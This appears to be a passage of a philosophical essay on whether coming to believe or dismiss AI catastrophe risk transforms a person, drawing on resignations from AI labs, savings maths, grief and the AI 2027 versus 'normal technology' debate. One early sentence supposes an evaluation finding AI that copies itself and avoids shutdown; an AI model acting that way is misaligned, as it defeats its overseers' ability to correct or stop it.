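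A sceptic makes a leap if she comes to trust long theoretical arguments that she used to distrust, and nothing in her old standards told her to. Her priors have then changed in a way that her earlier self couldn't have endorsed. From outside, she may look just like someone who has learned something, because she will cite the same arguments. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes close to accusing some worried people of such a leap. He criticises people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and call for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. But he also says that many others have thought about it soberly for years, so the fact that someone is worried about AI risk doesn't show how they came to be worried.

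The cruxes from the adversarial collaboration offer a better test, because participants said in 2023 how various answers would change their minds. Most of these questions will be settled by 2030. If METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down, the sceptics should become more worried by roughly the amount they predicted. If nobody finds this, the worried group should become less worried. Anyone whose view hasn't changed will have to explain what else she has learned since 2023 that offsets the result.

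## What happens to people's lives when their view of AI risk changes?

Suppose a woman's credence in an AI catastrophe rises from 1% to 20%. She might resign, stop paying into her pension and lie awake at night. She might also carry on as before, as many smokers do after reading about lung cancer.

Even if leaving an AI company greatly changed how an engineer lives, it wouldn't be personally transformative unless her core preferences or her sense of who she is also changed. Paul adds in the 2019 précis that this personal change comes from what a person learns through the new experience, and that it lasts even if the person can reverse the outward decision. The engineer could ask for her old job back, but after such a change she would no longer want the same things from it.

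People's accounts of their own lives can show that such changes happen, but not how common they are.

### Leaving a job or a degree

Steven Adler led safety research at OpenAI. When he announced that he had left, he wrote that he was “pretty terrified by the pace of AI development”. When he thought about where he would raise a future family, or how much to save for retirement, he couldn't help wondering, “Will humanity even make it to that point?” (Fortune, 2025).

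Alice Blair enrolled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and later dropped out. “I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI,” she said, in an interview quoted in Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) A degree takes years and its benefits come later, so anyone who expected to die before graduating would have a reason to leave, whatever their values. Blair may have been wrong about the danger, but her decision doesn't suggest that her core preferences had changed.

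Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. He left the industry because he concluded that no company could responsibly build an AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He seems to have wanted caution all along and to have changed his mind about whether an AI company could provide it on its own.

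Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that the danger is grave. He put the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company was “trying its best” but had no plan yet for keeping a superhuman system obedient. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, however. He and Coxon disagree about whether working there reduces or increases the danger, so a high estimate of the risk can't explain Coxon's resignation on its own.

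Mrinank Sharma's change was more striking. He left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 to take a degree in poetry and devote himself to “the practice of courageous speech” (quoted by Frankie Elliott for the radio station LBC). This looks much more like a change in what someone cares about, but Sharma may have loved poetry for years, and AI was only one of his reasons. In *A 'World in Peril'*, Hawley (2026) quotes Sharma's letter, where he wrote that the world is in danger “not just from AI, or bioweapons” but from several connected crises. Hawley reports that he also mentioned pressures inside the organisation.

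### Savings and children

Adler's question about retirement has a fairly simple answer if a person's preferences stay fixed. Suppose a woman divides her income between the present and her old age, and each extra pound she spends in either period is worth less to her than the one before. If *s* is the share she saves, she could choose *s* to maximise

ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln(*s*),

where *w* is how much her old age counts compared with the present, allowing for the chance that she won't live to see it. The best share is then *w*/(1 + *w*). If *w* is 0.25 when she ignores AI, she should save 20%. The numbers are invented:

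| Chance that AI kills her before she retires | *w* | Share of income to save |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.225 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.125 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.025 | 2% |

The calculation leaves out the possibility that AI will make everyone rich, or will put her out of work at 45 and make her savings more important. Still, it suggests that a 10% risk is a reason to save slightly less, and that only someone close to certain of catastrophe should almost stop saving. Her preferences are the same in every row, so even in the last one she needn't have been personally transformed.

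The decision to have children is harder to calculate. A woman who fears an AI catastrophe has to ask how long her child would live, as well as what motherhood would be like for her. Adler still spoke of a future family despite his fear. Duncan Sabien has written that he sees a "frighteningly high likelihood" of dying before his child turns twelve.

Sabien's *A Way to Be Okay* (2023) is about coping with dread. It doesn't advise anyone on whether to have children, but one of its arguments applies to that decision. When the Taliban returned to power in Afghanistan in 2021, critics said that twenty years of American occupation had achieved nothing. Sabien takes no position on whether the occupation was worth it, but points out that girls went to school during those twenty years, and that this still matters. By the same reasoning, a childhood can be good even if a catastrophe cuts it short. Someone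 could accept this and still think it wrong to expose a child to that danger.

### Rest, friends and a sense of purpose

Anna Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on how to think more clearly. Over twelve years, she talked to "small hundreds" of people who were coming to believe that AI might radically transform the world. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she guesses that this process is often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

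Her examples are mostly about everyday life. Someone who used to buy an occasional hot cocoa starts to wonder whether buying one means he doesn't care about the world. Someone else goes to the beach with friends, beer and a guitar because avoiding burnout is on her to-do list, and finds she can no longer just enjoy it. Others stop studying mathematics or history for fun, or lose interest in their partner's work. Some begin to doubt whether honesty matters when the stakes are so high, and some think they should let a near-stranger at an AI safety organisation plan their career.

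These changes come closer to Paul's definition than a resignation does, because they affect what people enjoy and what they think is worth caring about. But Salamon thinks many of them are a kind of confusion. A child may learn that she should care about her friends because God wants her to. If she loses her faith, she may doubt for a while whether friendship matters, although atheists care about their friends too. She has to work out reasons that don't depend on God. Similarly, someone who has only thought about honesty in ordinary circumstances may have to work out new reasons for it when their view of AI risk changes.

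On this explanation, people lose track of the reasons for their values but keep the values. If they later find other reasons, they will have had a bad year rather than a personal transformation. Someone would be transformed if they came to see friends and sleep only as ways to stay productive, and kept seeing them that way. Salamon doesn't give figures for how many people recover.

Salamon also thinks the workshops may have caused some of the trouble. New participants would say "I know it's not rational, but I also like" some hobby, which protected the hobby from their other goals. The workshops encouraged them to make their goals more consistent, and this sometimes removed the protection. They also taught people to explain studying for an exam by naming a result they wanted to bring about, rather than by saying they were students. She thinks the same defences got in the way of participants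 who were thinking about their jobs or relationships and not about AI at all. So a person who gave up history after such a workshop may have been reacting more to the teaching than to the risk.

A new job can affect someone's life in similar ways to a new view of AI risk. Someone who goes to work on AI safety may move to another city, work long hours and have lunch every day with colleagues who talk about extinction. If she sleeps badly, the cause may be her belief, her job or both. Researchers could help separate the two by comparing her with people who became just as worried but kept their old jobs and friends, and with people who took similar jobs without becoming worried.

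Researchers could make these comparisons by surveying the same people twice, as Kestin and Soares did with their Harvard audience. The two surveys would have to cover sleep, savings, friendships and plans as well as the probability of catastrophe, and be a year or more apart. A survey that only measured distress among AI safety workers couldn't distinguish the effects of the belief from those of the work, or show whether anxious people were more likely to choose that work.

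### Grief

According to *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, several events in April 2022 made many people much more pessimistic about humanity's chances. It describes the “utterly crushing weight” of expecting to lose everyone and everything one values within a decade or two.

Dying may be the best comparison. The philosopher Chung, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote about the gap between himself and other people when he knew he would soon die. According to the encyclopedia, when people truly acknowledge that they are dying, their priorities and their experience of the world may change in ways they can't explain to anyone else. A person who fully expected AI to kill her within ten years might go through something similar. Carel and Kidd, who want to broaden Paul's account, include transformations that are bad for the person and trace them to human vulnerability and affliction.

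The comparison with a dying patient works less well for someone who puts the risk at 20%. She isn't ill, she more likely than not has decades ahead of her, and her fear rests on arguments her neighbours may never have heard. She may feel as cut off as the patient does, but that could be because her neighbours disagree with her.

Sabien believes catastrophe is likely and says he has grieved, but he still makes plans and enjoys his life. He thinks people feel all right only if they have a plan they expect to work, and a plan that requires being alive in thirty years may no longer feel safe. So he measures his success by whether he has done his best in the circumstances, which he thinks no disaster can take from him.

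Sabien compares a person to a sculptor and a sculpture. The sculpture is someone's present job, skills and relationships, and the sculptor is whatever guides their development. Sabien's sculpture has changed a lot. He has worked as a schoolteacher, and during the pandemic he went into the wilderness with a group of AI researchers. But he thinks the sculptor has hardly changed, just as *y* = 2*x* + 7 remains the same equation when a different *x* gives a different *y*. The distinction between sculpture and sculptor is almost exactly the one between acting on new beliefs and having new core preferences. If Sabien is right about himself, he has changed his life without a personal transformation.

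Sabien's spouse, Logan Strohl, commented that the method sounded rather self-deceptive. Strohl had earlier written about the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard's story of a man who can't marry the princess he loves. The man could decide that the brewer's rich widow would be just as good, but then he would have stopped valuing the princess only because he couldn't have her. If Sabien had made himself feel better by caring less about whether humanity survives, his core preferences would have changed after all, and for a poor reason. Sabien replied that he believes in valuing things whether or not he can attain them. He came to agree that people should be ready for what Kierkegaard called infinite resignation, which means giving up hope of having the princess while continuing to love her.

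### People who worry less

*Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a list of resources for people distressed by AI risk, summarises an essay that treats much of the alarm on the forum LessWrong as a kind of addiction. The essay's writer thinks many people there use intense thought about AI to hide from emotional pain, and advises them to “get sober”. He argues that someone whose body is reacting to an emergency isn't seeing the world accurately if nothing she does in the next few minutes will make a difference.

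This advice goes too far, because fear can be appropriate even when there is nothing to do, as when a patient is waiting for a biopsy result. But it shows that leaving an alarmed community is different from lowering one's estimate of the risk. A woman could stop reading the forum, sleep better and still think the risk is 20%, or she could change her estimate and keep her friends there.

People can become less pessimistic about timing and keep living as before. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes people who now think there may be a little more time but still consider AI safety extremely urgent. One of them says that AGI would be a huge deal even if it were only possible within the next 30 years. Expecting the danger in fifteen years instead of five might change how she saves for retirement, but it doesn't give her much reason to change careers.

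*You will be OK* is more reassuring. It argues that AI will progress continuously but unevenly, so the world will keep needing people, especially smart and caring ones, for at least several decades. A student convinced by this would have a reason to finish her degree. A safety researcher might have a harder time, because she could lose the feeling that her work was more important than anything else, and perhaps some of her friends. Salamon's explanation would apply to her too if preventing extinction had motivated her for years, since she would have to find a new motivation.

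Another essay, *A future where everyone is okay*, is by someone who grew up expecting the End Times, with the persecution of Christians and seas of blood. The writer no longer believes in this, but is quite worried about AI and recognises the anguish other people feel about the future. Such a childhood may make a person quicker to expect catastrophe. It might also make them calmer, since they have already expected one that didn't come.

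### Whose stories reach the public

Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's letter had about a million in two days. Fortune (2026) reports these figures and attributes the difference more to the political mood than to the argument. The size of a person's audience is therefore weak evidence of how typical that person is.

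People who change nothing also have little to announce. Suppose that 1,000 people come to hold a high estimate of AI risk. The numbers are invented:

| What happens to them | Number of people | Share who write about it | Public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| They leave their job or degree | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| They stay but are very distressed | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| They live much as before | 800 | 1% | 8 |

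Nearly half of the accounts come from the 5% who left, and fewer than a fifth come from the 80% who live much as before. Salamon's hundreds of conversations partly avoid this bias because people didn't have to publish anything to be included, but those who found the subject upsetting may have been more likely to seek her out.

Distress can also stay hidden. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear in private. Salamon has met people who told her that AI risk was only abstract to them, then burst into tears when she asked certain questions. Some people whose lives seem unchanged may be more affected than they appear or realize, although questions about everyone dying could make someone cry even if they had never worried about AI.

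### Could they have seen it coming?

A new belief isn't transformative in Paul's sense if people could foresee how it would change them and approved of the change beforehand. Coxon apparently thinks people can foresee some of the change. In a post quoted in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he asks researchers at AI companies to consider “what the next few years will actually feel like” and decide now whether to call for different conditions.

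Changes to people's plans are the easiest to foresee. A researcher who puts the risk from AI at 5% can write down that she would leave her company if she came to think it was 50%. If her estimate later reaches 50% and she leaves, she will be doing what her earlier self would have wanted.

Many people told Salamon that they avoided thinking about AI scenarios because they were afraid of becoming unstable. They had roughly predicted what could happen to them and stayed away, like the sceptic who won't try prayer. Some changed their minds after learning techniques at the Center for Applied Rationality that made them feel safer. At least one of them later reported having been wrong about being safer. That person knew there was a danger but misjudged it, which is an ordinary mistake about risk and doesn't require an unimaginable experience.

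Gradual changes may be the hardest to foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a couple who meet for coffee, then for dinner, and decades later realise they could never have imagined being so close to another person, though no single step was transformative. Someone might similarly read an essay about AI, go to a workshop, take a job and move in with colleagues. At the start she could probably have predicted working harder and worrying more, but not that she would stop enjoying the beach. If she is enjoying it again two years later, without having to put it on a list, she was probably disoriented for a time and still cares about what she used to care about.

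## Does a request to take AI risk seriously, or to dismiss it, demand a leap?

An accountant puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%. Her brother, who works in AI safety, tells her to take the risk seriously, and a colleague tells her to forget about it. Her brother may want her to read the arguments, raise her credence or change her life. The colleague may want her to stop paying attention, lower her credence almost to zero, or plan as if the world will carry on much as it is.

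### Six requests

She can decide whether to read the arguments the way she would decide how to spend any other evening. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that four hours of reading would show her something worth acting on, and that knowing it would be worth 200 hours to her. The expected value of the reading is then ten hours, which is more than the four it takes.

She can't raise her credence as a favour to her brother, but she can ask whether she has enough evidence to raise it. To get from 1% to 20% by conditionalizing, she needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Her brother's opinion is some evidence, though given where he works, he would probably hold it whether or not the catastrophe is coming. If he asks her to trust long chains of abstract argument, which she has always distrusted, he is asking her to change one of her standards,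 and she can't use conditionalization to decide whether to do that.

Some changes to her life, such as saving slightly less, follow from her credence and the preferences she already has. But if her brother wants her to take a job like his, she would face the problem Paul describes, because the work might change what she enjoys and cares about.

The colleague's advice to stop paying attention is sensible for most alarming subjects, because nobody can follow them all. But if she took it, she would also miss any evidence that she had been wrong to stop. She could reduce this risk by looking at the subject again once a year.

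Asking her to lower her credence from 1% to 0.001% is a much bigger request than it sounds. She would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is, and a colleague dismissing the risk isn't evidence that strong.

She can plan on normality without lowering her credence. Whether it is 1% or 20%, a pension and a mortgage will probably turn out to be useful. Most people who plan this way have drifted into it, so it doesn't feel like a decision, but anyone who takes out a thirty-year mortgage is betting that the next thirty years will be fairly normal.

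She can therefore use her present standards to assess most of what she is being asked. Those standards may be inadequate if someone asks her to trust a kind of argument she distrusts, distrust a kind she relies on, or take up a life that would change what she wants.

### AI as a normal technology

The best evidence that standards differ comes from a public disagreement that began in April 2025, when the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) offered an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because businesses have to turn each new capability into products and then learn to use them. They also think people can keep control of AI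 without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls the view of AI as normal technology a worldview, meaning a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, "epistemic tools", predictions and possibly values that reinforce one another. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, often asks them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. They decline because they think writing such scenarios makes sense only within the other worldview. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that the main disagreement is "paradigmatic".

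Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that a well-grounded estimate needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players have, and that there is neither for an AI catastrophe. The AI Futures Project answers that estimates for nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk, are hardly more reliable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. This is a good answer because it shows that people already take precautions against dangers whose probability they can't agree on, though it doesn't make the estimates for AI reliable.

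The two sides also differ over when to trust a trend. The AI Futures Project recalls economist Tyler Cowen's column of 3 March 2020 on two reactions to Covid. "Growthers" looked at how fast the virus was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" pointed out that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted the worst scenarios even if they couldn't say exactly why. The growthers were right about Covid, but the group mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet as a possible case where base-raters were right, and one pandemic can't show which habit works better in general. Someone could count past alarms, but growthers and base-raters would probably disagree about which ones resemble AI.

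More data hasn't helped much so far. To show how quickly AI is spreading, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two also report that each side grows more certain of its own interpretation as evidence comes in. We would expect this if the two sides' standards differ, but these figures may just measure different things, in which case a better survey would help.

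### Arguments one can't refute

Suppose the accountant reads her brother's favourite essay on AI risk and can't find anything wrong with it. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, argues that people in her position are often right not to change their minds.

As a young man, Scott Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric theory of ancient history and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other eccentrics. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so most of the proofs had to be bad. Alexander concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field and went back to believing professors of archaeology.

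The same Bayesian reasoning applies here as for a foreseen conversion. If false arguments would convince the accountant as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and her credence should stay at 1%. Even if true arguments convinced her 90% of the time and false ones only 30%, her credence should rise to only about 3%.

This argument defends keeping a credence, so it doesn't help the colleague who wants her to lower hers to 0.001%. If she is a poor judge of arguments that AI is dangerous, she is presumably also a poor judge of arguments that it is safe.

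She can test her judgment by copying Alexander's method. She could read the best case for alarm, the best case for calm, and a few well-written predictions of unrelated disasters. If she finds each one convincing until she reads the next, she should give little weight to how convincing her brother's essay felt. She will then have learned from her own record, by standards she already accepted, how far to trust such arguments, so no leap is involved.

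Alexander's solution is harder to apply to AI risk, because the professors disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are both eminent, and she can't defer to both. He also admits that the policy has a drawback. He thinks people who never learn to resist clever arguments are the only ones who can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false, though they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in quack medicine.

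Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*. This needn't contradict his practice of ignoring convincing arguments, since he does so only on notoriously deceptive subjects that he knows little about. He may think he can judge the arguments about AI, while the accountant reasonably thinks she can't.

### What each side would count as evidence

The two camps agree on a surprising amount for people with rival worldviews. In July 2025, members of both looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and found none. That November, Asterisk published their joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points of agreement. They agree, for example, that nobody has solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, that current AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and that developers should submit to independent audits.

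Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if someone develops and deploys "strong AGI" within a decade. The statement defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. In their guide, they add that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it repeatedly improves its own design.

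The other side has already changed its forecasts. Between April and November 2025, the three *AI 2027* authors who worked on the statement moved their median dates for strong AGI later by two to four years, partly because of events during those months.

Both camps therefore accept forecasts, tests and events as evidence, and people who share that much don't need a leap to learn from each other. They may need patience, because much of what will happen soon fits both views:

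| What might happen | Would it help decide between the two views? |
|---|---|
| AI matches human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Hardly, because both sides thought this possible |
| At the end of 2029, AI still can't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website | Hardly, because neither side would be very surprised |
| One new model is disappointing or impressive | Not according to Narayanan and Kapoor, whose view is about how slowly AI affects society |
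| AI clearly beats trained teams of people at forecasting elections | Partly, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it won't |
| Someone deploys strong AGI before 2035 | Yes |

Suppose the accountant is evenly divided between the two views, and then sees something that had a probability of 0.8 if the first view is true and 0.7 if the second is. Her credence in the first view should rise only from 50% to about 53%. With evidence this weak, two people could follow the rules perfectly and still disagree for years, so a long disagreement doesn't show that their standards differ.

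But shared standards for evidence don't settle what probability people should start from, which may be one reason the adversarial collaboration on AI risk changed its participants' views so little. The accountant would be making a leap if she went from 1% to 20% only because she had decided to start where her brother starts, and so would a worried person who dropped to 0.1% because she had adopted a sceptic's starting point.

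Schwenkler answers that people may reason from what they know but not from what they merely believe. This helps only a little here, because the accountant knows that many predictions of doom have failed but doesn't know that this one will.

### Trying the life on

Paul has come closest to discussing a commitment like this in *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul 2019). The chapter is about transformative choices faced by people who have already joined effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. It doesn't discuss whether joining is itself a leap. Its definition of personal transformation is easier to apply to worldviews than the slightly narrower one in Paul's book because it includes a change in a core belief or practice.

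Sebo and Paul's main example is a graduate choosing between further study, law school and a job in finance, where she could earn millions and give them away. She wonders whether a few years among bankers would make her less committed to giving. She might also remain committed but come to think that she needed to spend more on herself to do good. They ask whether she would then be responding to new arguments or rationalising habits she had picked up at work. Someone who joins an AI company because she thinks she can make it safer could ask herself the same question, as could someone who joins a group that wants to shut the company down.

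Other people's careers are some guide, but the movement was young and nobody had followed many such people for long. Sebo and Paul think a summer internship would also help the graduate, but they point out that an internship like the real job may already start to change her preferences, while one that isn't won't teach her what the job is like.

The difficulty is real, but they overstate it if they mean that a trial can teach her only as much as it changes her. In three months she could learn that she hates the hours or that her manager ignores bad news, and neither discovery would have to change what she cares about. The accountant could likewise do the books for an AI safety charity one day a week while keeping her job and her friends. She would learn something about the work and the people, but not how she would feel after five years of it.

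The graduate could instead consider only lives that she can imagine fairly well. Sebo and Paul point out that an effective altruist might have good reasons for this rule, but that following it could mean missing the option that would do the most good. They don't say how to choose. They also ask how far she should defer to preferences she might have later, including those she would have as a banker who no longer wanted to give. Many effective altruists aim to be impartial, which seems to favour giving the banker's preferences some weight. By the same reasoning, the accountant should give weight to the preferences of both the self who worries about extinction and the self who never thinks about it, so she can't use this reasoning to decide which of them to become.

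### Acting on a middling credence

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against looking for a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They think the two views rest on such different accounts of how technology affects society that anyone who mixes them may contradict herself. They also think that if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

They may be right about mixing the two theories, but giving each theory a probability doesn't mix them. A doctor who thinks a patient has either flu or malaria can order a blood test and treat the fever without believing in a disease halfway between the two.

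The same goes for policy. Here are three options with invented values:

| Policy | If AI is a normal technology | If *AI 2027* is roughly right |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | −100 |
| Require audits and incident reports | 2 | −80 |
| Ban the largest training runs | −20 | −30 |

If the accountant's credence in the second column is *p*, doing nothing is worth −100*p*, audits are worth 2 − 82*p* and the ban is worth −20 − 10*p*. Audits beat doing nothing at every value of *p*, and they beat the ban when *p* is below about 0.31.

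She can therefore support audits without a precise credence, and without deciding which worldview is better. The two camps do agree on audits, and the AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". But she needs a more precise credence to judge the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal, so someone who can only say that *p* is between 0.05 and 0.6 can't tell whether a ban is worth it. With a middling credence, she can act now where the answer is the same across that range, and can see where she needs to know more.

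### Tests agreed in advance

She would learn more from future events if the two sides agreed beforehand on how to interpret them. They have said that they are working together on measurements that would show early which of their two predicted futures is happening. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a warning system for when agents become capable enough to have large effects on the world. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have helped write a proposal to measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. An agent that books the right flight nine times out of ten scores well on average, but few people would rely on it to book an important trip.

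Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect the trained people to have simple computer tools, and in the guide they say that advances in AI can improve human performance too. If a team of forecasters wins with the help of a powerful AI, it isn't obvious which side was right, so the testers would have to decide in advance which tools the team may use. They would also have to decide what counts as acting against one's interests, since a man who gives £50 to charity after talking to a chatbot may be glad he did.

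Tests that both sides agree on can't settle everything. If the worst happens suddenly, nobody will be left to check the result. If strong AGI still hasn't arrived in 2040, a worried person can say that it is coming in 2050, though her own deadline will already have passed.

### How talk of a leap protects people from criticism

Calling a view a worldview can honestly explain why two people keep misunderstanding each other, but it can also excuse them from answering each other's arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to reply to Alexander point by point, saying that he had talked past them and that they would probably talk past him. They still answer several of his points, and they say that moderated conversations, of which they had eight to ten in a year, work better than written replies.

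*AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay sets out to state a worldview but makes many specific claims. For example, the post accepts that benchmarks often fail to measure how useful an AI is, but disagrees with the essay's conclusions about AI's impact. Readers can check claims like these without adopting any worldview. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their central thesis is almost a tautology to people who share their view of technology. If so, the thesis can't by itself show that AI will be easy to control. That claim is much more specific and needs its own evidence.

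The word "normal" can make the view hard to pin down. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee company bosses handing most of their big decisions to AI. A critic may wonder what wouldn't count as normal if that does, though strong AGI within a decade is at least one example.

The other side can also shield its view from criticism. The AI Futures Project expects self-improving AI to become so capable that its critics' calculations about what AI can't do will be "moot". If the group gives that answer to every obstacle, no obstacle can count against its forecast. It also says its strongest reply is everything it has written. That may be true, but few critics have time to read it all, and those who don't can always be told they have missed the point. But the group then answers six of the essay's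 claims one by one, including the claim that safety worries will slow AI's spread.

People can also accuse each other of making a leap. The accountant may hear from her colleague that her brother has joined a religion, and from her brother that the colleague is in denial. Either could be right about how the other came to his view, but neither accusation shows whether AI is dangerous. If her brother says she would understand after a year in his office, she can ask what he learned there that he can't explain to her in writing.
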